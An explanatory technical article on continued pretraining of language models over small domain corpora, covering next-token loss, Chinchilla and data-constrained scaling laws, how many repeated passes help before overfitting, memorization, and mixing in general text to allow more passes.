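# Multi-Epoch Continued Pretraining on Small Domain Corpora

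## What does it mean to train a finished model further on a small corpus?

Continued pretraining is the further training of an already trained language model on new raw text, such as biomedical papers or web pages in a minority language. As in its original training, the model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actual next piece more probable. The purpose is usually to make a general model good at one field or language. Specialist text is often scarce, so the model may have to be trained on the same documents many times. Each complete pass through the corpus is called an epoch. How many epochs help has to be determined by experiment, and the experiments can take a lot of computation. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs to study one version of the question in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*.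 Fewer researchers have studied what else the model picks up, such as facts or a manner of answering.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. Studies of repeated text use models with about 15 million to 70 billion parameters.

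The next-token loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

where xₜ is the token that actually stood at position t. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on it, and a model that gave it one tenth incurs 2.30. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, minimize this quantity (as a sum rather than an average) when they continue the training of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some studies report bits per byte instead, which uses base-2 logarithms and spreads the error over bytes of text rather than tokens.

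Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters and learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the web.

### Continued pretraining and its neighbours

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) wrote the usual reference for continued pretraining, *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, which had already been trained on 160 gigabytes of English text, and trained it further on one of four domains at a time, with a single pass over between 2.1 and 8.1 billion tokens. Loss on held-out documents fell from 1.32 to 0.99 for biomedical papers and from 1.63 to 1.34 for computer science. It rose slightly for news, which RoBERTa's original corpus already covered. The gains carried over to practical tasks. In classifying why one computer science paper cites another, the adapted model scored 75.4, compared with 63.0 for plain RoBERTa.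 A control model trained further on news scored 66.4, so most of the improvement came from the relevance of the text rather than the additional training alone.

Gururangan and colleagues named this domain-adaptive pretraining, and credit work from 2018 and 2019 with earlier versions of the idea. They also tried task-adaptive pretraining, which uses only the unlabelled texts of the task itself. They trained RoBERTa for 100 passes over these tiny datasets and found consistent gains. The number of passes does not transfer directly to current models. RoBERTa learns by filling in masked words, and the experimenters masked different words on each pass, so each pass was a partly new exercise, whereas a next-token model is trained on the same predictions every time.

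Unlike continued pretraining, training from scratch starts with random parameters, so everything the model can do comes from the text of that one run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, for example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models only on 200 million tokens of web text. Much of the evidence on repetition comes from runs of this kind, because the experimenter then knows exactly what text the model was trained on and how often it was repeated. The results may not hold for a model that already predicts ordinary English well.

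Instruction finetuning, by contrast, uses requests paired with the responses the developer wants. The two kinds of training data can differ only slightly. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) built both from the same data, keeping the task instructions for instruction tuning and deleting them for domain adaptation. Still, continued pretraining data isn't designed to include examples of desired behaviour, so if the model's answers change in tone or opinion, the change came from the raw text.

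Papers use these terms loosely. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, uses "finetuning" for plain next-token training on a domain corpus, which is continued pretraining by the definition above. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) uses the word the same way in much of its work.

### Signs of learning and of damage

Validation loss is the average next-token loss on documents kept out of training. A hospital with 10,000 discharge letters might train on 9,500 of them and measure the loss on the other 500.

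A model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss rises. Kim and colleagues saw this in models with 300 million parameters. Extra passes over their 200 million tokens lowered validation loss at first, but further passes raised it.

Verbatim memorization means that the model can reproduce a training passage word for word from its opening. For example, a model has memorized part of a patient's letter if the first line is enough to make it produce the next line exactly. Slack and Al Moubayed test for this by prompting the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training document and letting it continue with the most probable token at each step. They count the passage as memorized if the next 20 tokens match the original exactly. Overfitting is detected on held-out documents and memorization on training documents, so a model can show one without the other.

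Training on a narrow corpus also tends to damage the model's earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes text similar to the original pretraining data into the later training. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, they added text from SlimPajama, a public web-based corpus, as a stand-in for Meta's unreleased pretraining data. Replay in this sense adds fresh text rather than repeating old documents. General text is a broader term for any abundant text that a developer mixes with a scarce corpus and does not repeat. In continued pretraining, general text and replay are often the same thing.

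### Counting passes

Once general text is in the mix, the number of passes depends on three quantities. The mixture weight h is the share of all training tokens that comes from the scarce corpus. Unique tokens are the tokens of that corpus counted once, however often the model reads them. The repetition factor r, the number of passes, is then

r = h × total training tokens / unique tokens

Sedova and colleagues give the formula in this form, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* uses different symbols for the same formula. For example, a corpus of 20 million tokens is roughly the length of 150 to 200 novels. In a training run of 2 billion tokens, a weight of 5% means the model reads 100 million tokens from that corpus, which is 5 passes. At 20% it reads 400 million, which is 20 passes.

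| Weight of the corpus (h) | Tokens read from the corpus | Passes (r) | General text in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20 million | 1 | 1.98 billion |
| 5% | 100 million | 5 | 1.9 billion |
| 20% | 400 million | 20 | 1.6 billion |
| 100% | 2 billion | 100 | none |

Once the corpus and the length of the run are fixed, a developer cannot choose the weight and the number of passes separately. A longer run at the same weight means more passes. At a weight of 5%, a run of 10 billion tokens would take the model through the 20-million-token corpus 25 times. To keep to a limit of 5 passes, called a repetition cap, the developer would have to cut the weight to 1%.

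Corpus size also affects the number of passes. At an equal weight, a corpus of 5 million tokens gets four times as many passes as one of 20 million. In *FictionalQA*, by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), invented documents made up 5% of every training batch, so the smaller document sets repeated much faster.

The value of r doesn't fully describe a run, either. Five passes could also mean a run of only 100 million tokens, all from the specialist documents. The model would train on each document just as often, but with no general text in between.

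### The Chinchilla law and its assumption

To say what a repeated token is worth, one needs to know what a new token is worth. The standard answer is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and arrived at what everyone now calls the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

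L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The first published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.36 and 0.36, which gives a loss of about 2.53. That run has 20 tokens per parameter (total training tokens divided by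 parameters), which is about the ratio that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute under the corrected law.

The law assumes that every token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues note in a footnote that their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained, so they could treat training loss as a fair estimate of loss on unseen text. Training loss is no longer a fair estimate when data is repeated, because a model can do better on documents it has been trained on five times than on new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) begin their criticism of the law with this assumption in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

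If we ignore the assumption that every token is new and count repeated tokens in D, then with β = 0.3658, five passes instead of one would cut the data term by 44%, and twenty would cut it by two thirds. This is nearly right for the first few passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, value a second-pass token at 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. But the formula still predicts a gain from the hundredth pass, and it cannot predict overfitting at any value of D. Researchers therefore speak of effective data, the amount of new text that would have helped as much as the repeated text did. The unmodified law in effect sets this equal to the number of tokens read.

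The law also describes training from scratch on one kind of text. For a finished model trained further on a new domain, it gives the general shape of the returns, but its constants should not be used to forecast them.

### How small is small?

Most experiments on small corpora use between about 3 million and 1 billion unique tokens. Kotha and Liang's controlled runs used 4 million tokens of target text, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* uses three corpora of about 300 million tokens each, and Sedova and colleagues mostly use 10 million to 1 billion. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 70,000 times the length of the 20-million-token corpus above. Corpus size relative to the model also matters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 million unique tokens has only 0.3 unique tokens per parameter.

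Some corpora are small because few people write the language. Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets. Others are small because they are private. An organisation's clinical notes, legal filings or customer conversations exist nowhere else, so it cannot download more. Historical texts are limited because nobody can write more of them. Developers also make some corpora small on purpose. When Sedova and colleagues kept only the top 1% of a web corpus by quality, they had 26 million tokens left.

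Researchers may shrink a corpus further to compare domains. Wang and colleagues wanted equal amounts of text from each domain, so they cut every collection to 68.6 million tokens, the size of the smallest, an archive of old books called Gutenberg. Training on a random part of a corpus in this way is called subsampling.

### What the model can take on

From here on, "trait" means any measurable property that the model takes from the corpus. Traits fall into three groups.

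How well the model predicts domain text is the easiest to measure, using validation loss or tests of skill in the domain. Factual recall needs a different test, because a model may predict the wording of a field well and still get its particulars wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ask questions about events that the model has seen only in documents, never in question form. How the model answers includes its style, its scores on personality questionnaires and its political leaning. Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave their models a multiple-choice version of the Big Five, a common scheme of five human personality dimensions. Such a score describes a pattern in the model's answers, whether or not the model has a personality.

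The groups are hard to separate in practice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about invented events, and its accuracy on four-choice questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. On questions about other invented events, which they had left out of training, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 43.4%. Most of the first gain must therefore have come from something more general than recall of facts, perhaps from learning what names and answers in such documents tend to look like. Without the questions about left-out events, the whole gain would have looked like new knowledge.

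## How much is another pass worth when all the text is repeated?

The easiest case to study is a run that trains only on the scarce corpus. The mixture weight is 100%, so training longer always means more passes. The models below all start from scratch. Adding general text would let them tolerate more passes, but leaving it out shows how repetition alone affects validation loss.

### The effective-data law of 2023

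In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues produced the formula that later work builds on or disputes. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes on parts of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. In one group of runs, they fixed the corpus at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model's size and the number of passes. In another, they fixed the model and the total number of tokens it was trained on, and varied how many of those tokens were unique.

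A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. For models with 2.8 billion parameters that read 55 billion tokens in total, the average score on 19 language tasks was 20.9 after one pass, 20.6 after four passes over a quarter of the text, 19.2 after 14 passes and 14.1 after 44. The common advice that four passes are nearly as good as new text comes from these runs, but the corpus in the four-pass runs had about five unique tokens for every parameter. A specialist corpus of 20 million tokens would match that ratio only for a model with 4 million parameters.

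To get a formula, they assumed that every repeat of a token is worth a fixed percentage less than the repeat before it. The values then form a geometric series, which they approximated as

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes are three repeats. R* is a constant that they fitted to the runs. Their value of 15.39 means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. For a corpus of 20 million tokens the formula gives:

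| Passes | Tokens read | Effective data | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 million | 20 million | 1 |
| 4 | 80 million | 75 million | 0.85 |
| 16 | 320 million | 212 million | 0.39 |
| 40 | 800 million | 303 million | 0.08 |
| No limit | – | 328 million | 0 |

By this formula, the second pass is worth 0.97 of a pass over new text, in line with Chai and Xiong's estimate. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes 2.5 times as much computation and adds 43% to the effective data. More passes can't raise the effective data above 16.4 times the size of the corpus.

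### Why the formula never predicts damage

In this formula, effective data rises with every pass, and predicted loss falls as effective data rises. So the predicted loss curve can flatten but can't turn upward, whatever the value of R*.

Muennighoff and colleagues knew that loss can rise with more passes. Their models trained for 44 passes ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicts. Before fitting the constants, they removed most of the runs in which extra passes or extra parameters had done harm, which left 182. They also tried a formula that allows for harm, fitting it to 296 runs that included the harmed ones. It predicted that repetition would become harmful only after tens of thousands of passes, and it overstated the returns from repetition before that point. They kept the simpler formula because a developer can stop training once the loss stops falling. This is reasonable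 for anyone who monitors validation loss during the run, but the formula can't predict when they will need to stop.

Xue and colleagues also reported in 2023 that multi-epoch training can degrade a model. According to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Xue's team then investigated what contributes to the degradation and which regularization methods (ways of discouraging a model from fitting its training text too closely) reduce it.

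### A law with a separate cost for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues added a term for this damage to the formula. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, for 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 passes. The runs with more than one pass used only 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million unique tokens.

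They began by fitting the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs alone. Then they used it to predict the repeated runs as though every repeated token were new. The gap between the prediction and the actual loss is the cost of repetition. It was larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger corpora, and it grew faster than the number of repeats. The simplest version of their law has one new constant, P:

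L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted the same as new ones. The fourth term is the penalty for repetition. With the fitted value of P = 0.023, if a model has as many parameters as the corpus has tokens, the penalty adds 0.023 to the loss for every repeat, but each repeat also lowers the data term (the loss from having too little text) as much as new text would.

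A four-parameter version fits better. Its penalty is

P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. (P takes a different value here and means little by itself.) Because δ is greater than 1, each repeat does more damage than the last. Two repeats cost 3.2 times as much as one, and fifteen cost 93 times as much. For a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, the published constants give:

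| Passes | Data term | Repetition penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

The best number of passes is 8. The model is worse after 16 passes than after 4, despite using four times the computation. For a model with 50 million parameters trained on the same corpus, the penalty is about a ninth as large, and the predicted loss is still falling at 16 passes, where the experiments end.

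The four-parameter law accounts for 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated FineWeb runs, the one-parameter law for 95%, and the effective-data formula for 58%. Lovelace and colleagues also refitted all the laws to the public results from 2023, which include runs of up to 64 passes. The penalty laws again did better, accounting for 94% to 96% of the variation, against 84% to 87% for the effective-data formula. But δ was 1.04 on those runs, so the penalty was nearly proportional to the number of repeats. The eventual rise in loss seems well established, but its steepness depends on the training set-up. Strong weight decay, for example, makes the rise much gentler.

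### Training the model that each law favours

A law with more constants will usually fit old runs better, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested the laws on new runs. They fixed a corpus and an amount of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, about six for each parameter and token read). The same number of FLOPs can train a large model for a few passes or a small one for many. Lovelace and colleagues calculated the best model size and number of passes under each law, trained a model with those settings and measured its perplexity, where lower is better.

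| Unique tokens and FLOPs | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million, 5×10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1×10^19 | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2×10^19 | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

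The penalty law did best in all three comparisons, and its models also best predicted the text of 19 language tasks. The middle row is nearly a tie, because the difference between 18.65 and 18.48 is only 0.009 in loss. Kim and colleagues measured about that much variation between runs that differed only in random seed (a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters). In the other rows, the penalty law beat the effective-data law by 0.04 and 0.09, which is too much for variation of that size to explain.

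Doubling the computation on the same 500 million tokens made the models chosen by the two older laws worse. The model chosen by the Chinchilla law worsened from 18.95 to 20.44 because the extra computation went partly into two more passes and partly into a larger model, which overfits sooner.

The terms of the penalty law explain the gain in the last row. A model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes is trained on less text in total than one with 700 million parameters and ten passes, so it loses 0.24 in the data term. It gains 0.14 from its size and 0.23 from the smaller penalty, for a predicted advantage of 0.13. The measured advantage was 0.14. This is good support for the law, especially as the larger model is about twice the size of any model used in the fit.

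### Why the advice reversed

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models trained for more passes. Their full law discounts surplus parameters in the same way as repeated tokens. Once a model has more than about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, each further parameter is worth less than the one before. The fitted decay constant was 5.31 for parameters and 15.39 for tokens, so surplus parameters lose value sooner than extra passes do, and extra computation should go mainly into passes.

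Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the baseline used in that fit. The 2023 paper took its Chinchilla constants from data points that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for C4, instead of fitting them to its own runs. Both groups used C4, but with different tokenizers, preprocessing and training code. The borrowed constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 29 single-pass runs, which a Chinchilla law should fit well because no data is repeated. Constants fitted to those 29 runs explain 99%. With the better baseline, the decay constant for parameters rises from 5.31 to 3,294, which means effectively no decay. The discount on large models had mostly compensated for the error in the baseline. Without that discount, the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer passes.

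This explains the formula's recommendation, but the 2023 paper also supports it with a measured result. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law prescribes reached a lower loss for the same compute. That corpus was 50 times larger than any in the later test, so each result may hold at its own scale. For a corpus of a few hundred million tokens, the comparisons by Lovelace and colleagues are the better evidence.

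A developer who adapts a finished model has usually settled its size already. The penalty law's direction still applies, so the larger the model is relative to the corpus, the fewer useful passes it gets. But the law's constants don't carry over to this setting. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters has 400 parameters for every token in a 20-million-token corpus, and the one-parameter law would add 9.2 to its loss on the first repeat. That penalty is as large as the whole loss of a model choosing at random among 10,000 tokens.

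### Where validation loss turns upward in other runs

Several groups have trained models beyond the best number of passes and recorded that number. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, varied the corpus size from 10 million to 100 million tokens with the model fixed, then varied the model with the corpus fixed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained one model for 100 passes on unaltered text as a baseline for their experiments with altered text. Kim and colleagues searched for the best number of passes at four model sizes, both with the usual weight decay (a constant pull of the parameters toward zero) and with a much stronger weight decay tuned for each model.

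| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, corpus varied | 85 million | 10 million to 100 million | 14 falling to 9 |
| Yang and colleagues, model varied | 11 million to 680 million | 100 million | 21 falling to 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, usual weight decay | 150 million and 300 million | 200 million | 8 |
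| Kim and colleagues, usual weight decay | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 200 million | 4 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 150 million and 300 million | 200 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 200 million | 8 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 146 million | 100 million | 59 |

Apart from the last row, the best number of passes ranges from 4 to 21. In each study that varied model size, larger models reached their best point in fewer passes, as the penalty law predicts. Yang and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the best number of passes.

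The reported best counts are approximate. Kim and colleagues tried only powers of two, so a best count of 8 means that 8 beat 4 and 16. They trained a separate model for each count and lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero by the end. Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and took measurements during a single run. This takes less compute, but developers normally lower the rate in a final stretch of training before releasing a model, and the best count for such a model might differ.

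Training past the best point can waste most of the computation and make the model worse. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at pass 16. It rose through the remaining 84 passes, which used about five sixths of the computation, and ended well above its value after a single pass.

The best count of 59 passes in the 2023 paper is far higher than the rest. Duplicates in the corpus don't explain it, since Muennighoff and colleagues found the same best count after removing duplicated text. The refits by Lovelace and colleagues suggest that the 2023 runs as a whole were unusually tolerant of repetition. Their one-parameter penalty has a coefficient of 0.023 when fitted to their own runs and only 0.003 when fitted to the 2023 runs. For a model with 146 million parameters and a corpus of 100 million tokens, the best count is about 9 with the constants from their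 own runs and about 75 with those from the 2023 runs. The two groups used different model designs, tokenizers and corpora, and nobody has isolated which difference is responsible. A developer who borrows a pass count from someone else's set-up can therefore be wrong by a factor of several, even at the same model and corpus size.

Validation loss can rise slightly and then fall again, so a small rise isn't always the turning point. Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, stopped training early in the fifth pass because its validation loss had gone up slightly. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar bumps at the start of a new pass in their largest models, but the loss soon started falling again. They think Galactica would have improved with more training. In models trained on 100 million tokens for several hundred passes, they also saw the loss climb at 200 passes and later come down,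 a pattern known as double descent. This pattern makes a curve fitted to such runs less reliable, and the penalty law doesn't describe it.

### What the later passes learn

Suppose a hospital's letters often contain the words "was discharged on", followed by a date. In the early passes the model learns that a date comes next, which helps it with any letter. In later passes it can also learn which date appeared in which letter. Training loss falls further, but on a new letter the model gives too much probability to dates it saw in training. The model learns both kinds of thing in every pass, but it exhausts the general patterns first because they recur in so many documents, and what remains to be learned is increasingly specific to this corpus.

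Yang and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a much simpler learner, a random-feature model, which sends each input through fixed random transformations and trains only the weights that combine the results. The model sees the same examples in the same order on every pass, and the theory describes how its errors on one pass relate to its errors on later ones.

The clearest result is for a model with exactly as many weights as examples. One part of its test error comes from patterns it hasn't learned yet, and this part shrinks during training. Another part starts small and, after a certain time, grows with the square root of training time. Test error is lowest when the second part begins to grow faster than the first shrinks. The second part grows even when the examples contain no errors, because the model fits chance patterns that arise from the combination of the examples it received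 and its own random transformations. A differently randomized model makes different mistakes of this kind, so averaging the predictions of several models removes much of the growth.

The theory matches the shape of the curve and explains why loss can rise even on perfectly clean text, but it doesn't predict the 9 to 14 passes. In the simple model without noise, the unlimited growth occurs only when the number of weights equals the number of examples, whereas language models overfit over a wide range of ratios. Language models also learn their own features, which the random-feature model can't do. Yang and colleagues describe the agreement with their language models as qualitative.

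### Does a larger corpus tolerate more passes?

Under the 2023 formula, four passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, whether the corpus holds 20 million tokens or 20 billion. Yan and colleagues argue that corpus size does matter. They define the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a corpus would have to be for one pass over it to do as well as K passes over the original.

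The derivation is for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The model trains for K passes over N examples whose answers contain random errors. While K is small, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to log(KN)/(KN). This depends only on the product KN, so a repeated example is as useful as a new one. When K is large, the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/N, so more passes don't reduce it. By then the model has fitted the errors in these particular examples, and only new examples could average them out. The change comes when K is on the order of log N. A larger corpus therefore has a lower loss floor but needs more passes to reach it.

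Log N grows slowly, rising by only 14% when N goes from 10 million examples to 100 million. The limit grows faster, as a power of N, for data in which a few features are very common and most are rare, as words are in a language. Yan and colleagues also trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, and the number of passes at which the gains levelled off rose in proportion to log N.

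Yang and colleagues found that the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew tenfold. The decline is modest compared with the effect of model size, but the regression theory suggests that the number should rise.

The conflict comes partly from what the two groups measured. Yan and colleagues looked for the point where further passes stop helping, and their theory assumes the best learning rate for each number of passes, so the loss levels off and never rises. Yang and colleagues used one constant learning rate and looked for the lowest loss before it starts to rise. The number of updates may also matter. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, one pass over 10 million tokens gives the model only about 76 updates, so a model trained on the smallest corpus may need several passes to get through the early stage of learning. Measured in tokens read, the larger corpus did support more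 training, with about 900 million tokens before the loss began to rise, compared with 140 million for the smallest.

Other evidence favours a mild increase in the best number of passes as the corpus grows. Kim and colleagues found such an increase when they also tuned weight decay. Under the four-parameter penalty law, the best count for a model with 250 million parameters rises by about one pass each time the corpus doubles, from 7 passes over 100 million tokens to 10 over 800 million. The learning rate schedule could still affect this trend, because the log N in the regression theory depends on a constant learning rate. Yan and colleagues show that when the learning rate falls during training, the reuse rate has a ceiling that doesn't grow with the corpus. They leave open how corpus size affects the approach to that ceiling.

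Above about 100 million tokens, a larger corpus can probably take slightly more passes. Of the studies that found a turning point, only Yang and colleagues report the best number of passes for corpora below 50 million tokens, and those results come from a single model size and a constant learning rate. The best number was highest for their smallest corpora, so there is no evidence yet that a corpus of 10 or 20 million tokens needs a stricter limit than one of 100 million for the same model.

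## Why does adding general text allow more passes?

When models train on the scarce corpus alone, the best number of passes is usually between 4 and 21. Mixing in general text can make 15 to 20 passes useful, and sometimes more, even for models that would otherwise overfit much earlier. The models in this section are again trained from scratch, as they would be if a developer mixed domain text into the original pretraining.

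### How a small repeated subset can damage the whole model

The early evidence on partial repetition was discouraging. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of those tokens were new, and the other 10% came from a small subset that the model read many times. They varied the size of the subset, so the repeated 10% might be 1 billion tokens read 10 times or 10 million tokens read 1,000 times.

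Repetition did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, and much less when there were far fewer or far more. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens repeated 100 times did about as well on new text as a model half its size.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of the training data, which brings its loss there to zero, but this uses so much capacity that it predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0, so training favours memorizing even though the model gets worse on every new document. The model can't memorize a large subset that repeats only a few times, and memorizing a tiny one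 takes little capacity.

Average loss can understate the harm. When 3% of the training text was repeated the most harmful number of times, the models' general loss matched that of models 1.15 times smaller. On a test of copying a paragraph that had appeared several times in the input, they did as badly as models up to three times smaller. Hernandez and colleagues traced this partly to weaker induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what followed.

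All their models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is a very long run for a small model and a short one for a large model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with run lengths that grow with the model, mostly around 20 tokens per parameter. Loss still peaked, at 1% to 4% above that of a run without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, they estimate that the worst setting wasted a third of the computation. This estimate depends on a curve fitted to only six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest.

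Neither experiment could show a benefit from repetition, because the repeated documents came from the same source as the new ones and the model would have learned more from new text. A developer with a specialist corpus, however, has no more new text of that kind and cares mainly about loss on the specialist domain.

### Fifteen to twenty passes in a mixture

Sedova and colleagues measured how repeating data from a scarce domain affects a model's loss in that domain. They mixed German, French, Swahili or mathematical web pages with general English text, and varied the size of the scarce corpus. Their models had 101 million to 805 million parameters, and most runs used about 100 training tokens per parameter. For each model and corpus, they tried many mixture weights and recorded the loss on held-out documents from the scarce domain.

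At high weights, the domain loss fell and then rose. For a given model, it began to rise after about the same number of passes whether the repetition came from a high weight or a small corpus. The best number of passes increased with the length of the run, reaching 15 to 20.

The weight needed for that many passes can be very small. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for the one with 539 million. The larger model's run was more than five times as long, so the two weights give similar numbers of passes, about 19 and 20.

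Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. When German text made up 20% of the mixture and the corpus held 100 million tokens, the larger models eventually got worse, while the smallest levelled off or kept improving. When each model used its best mixture weight, the larger models had the lower loss at every run length. On seven German benchmarks, the model with 539 million parameters averaged 38.8% with 50 million German tokens, while the model with 101 million parameters needed 1 billion to reach 38.6%. The larger model used far more computation, but that may be worthwhile for a developer who can't get more text.

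### What the general text contributes

General text could help by limiting overfitting, or by teaching the model things the scarce corpus doesn't contain. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, looked for both effects in about 1,000 runs with 200 million tokens of Arabic. They compared mixing in English with the usual alternative of continuing to train on Arabic alone while tuning the learning rate and weight decay.

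| Parameters | Best passes, Arabic alone | Best Arabic weight in a mixture | Passes at that weight | Lower Arabic loss from tuning | Lower Arabic loss from mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 380 million | 27 | 33% | 20 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 600 million | 21 | 14% | 20 | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1.43 billion | 7 | 10% | 50 | 3.1% | 12.9% |

The largest model overfitted after 7 passes over Arabic alone, but its best mixture with English allowed about 50. These figures are rough because the experiments used 20, 50 and 100 passes, with nothing in between. The 380-million-parameter model took fewer passes in the mixture than on Arabic alone, probably because each extra Arabic pass displaces some English in a run of fixed length. The 150-million-parameter model did best with no English. So general text raises the number of useful passes mainly when the model is large for its corpus.

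The arithmetic of Hernandez and colleagues may explain why adding general text delays overfitting. If the repeated text is only 2% of the mixture, memorizing it while the loss on everything else rises to the same 2.2 would give an average loss of 0.98 × 2.2 = 2.16, which is worse than the 2.0 without memorization. New text may also erase what the model has memorized. Hernandez and colleagues found that models which had overfitted a repeated subset lost most of that overfitting soon after switching to training on Python code.

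The second benefit, added knowledge, shows up on test questions. Jeha and colleagues estimated how much unique Arabic text a model trained only on Arabic would need to match one trained on the mixture. To reach the same validation loss, the model with 380 million parameters would need about 2 times as much Arabic text and the largest model about 3 times, but to do as well on simple science questions translated into Arabic, they would need 2 times and 8 times as much. The Arabic-only models scored 30% to 32% on these questions, where guessing gives 25%. English text contains facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic lack, but those facts do little to help a model predict ordinary Arabic sentences. A developer who looks only at domain validation loss may therefore undervalue general text.

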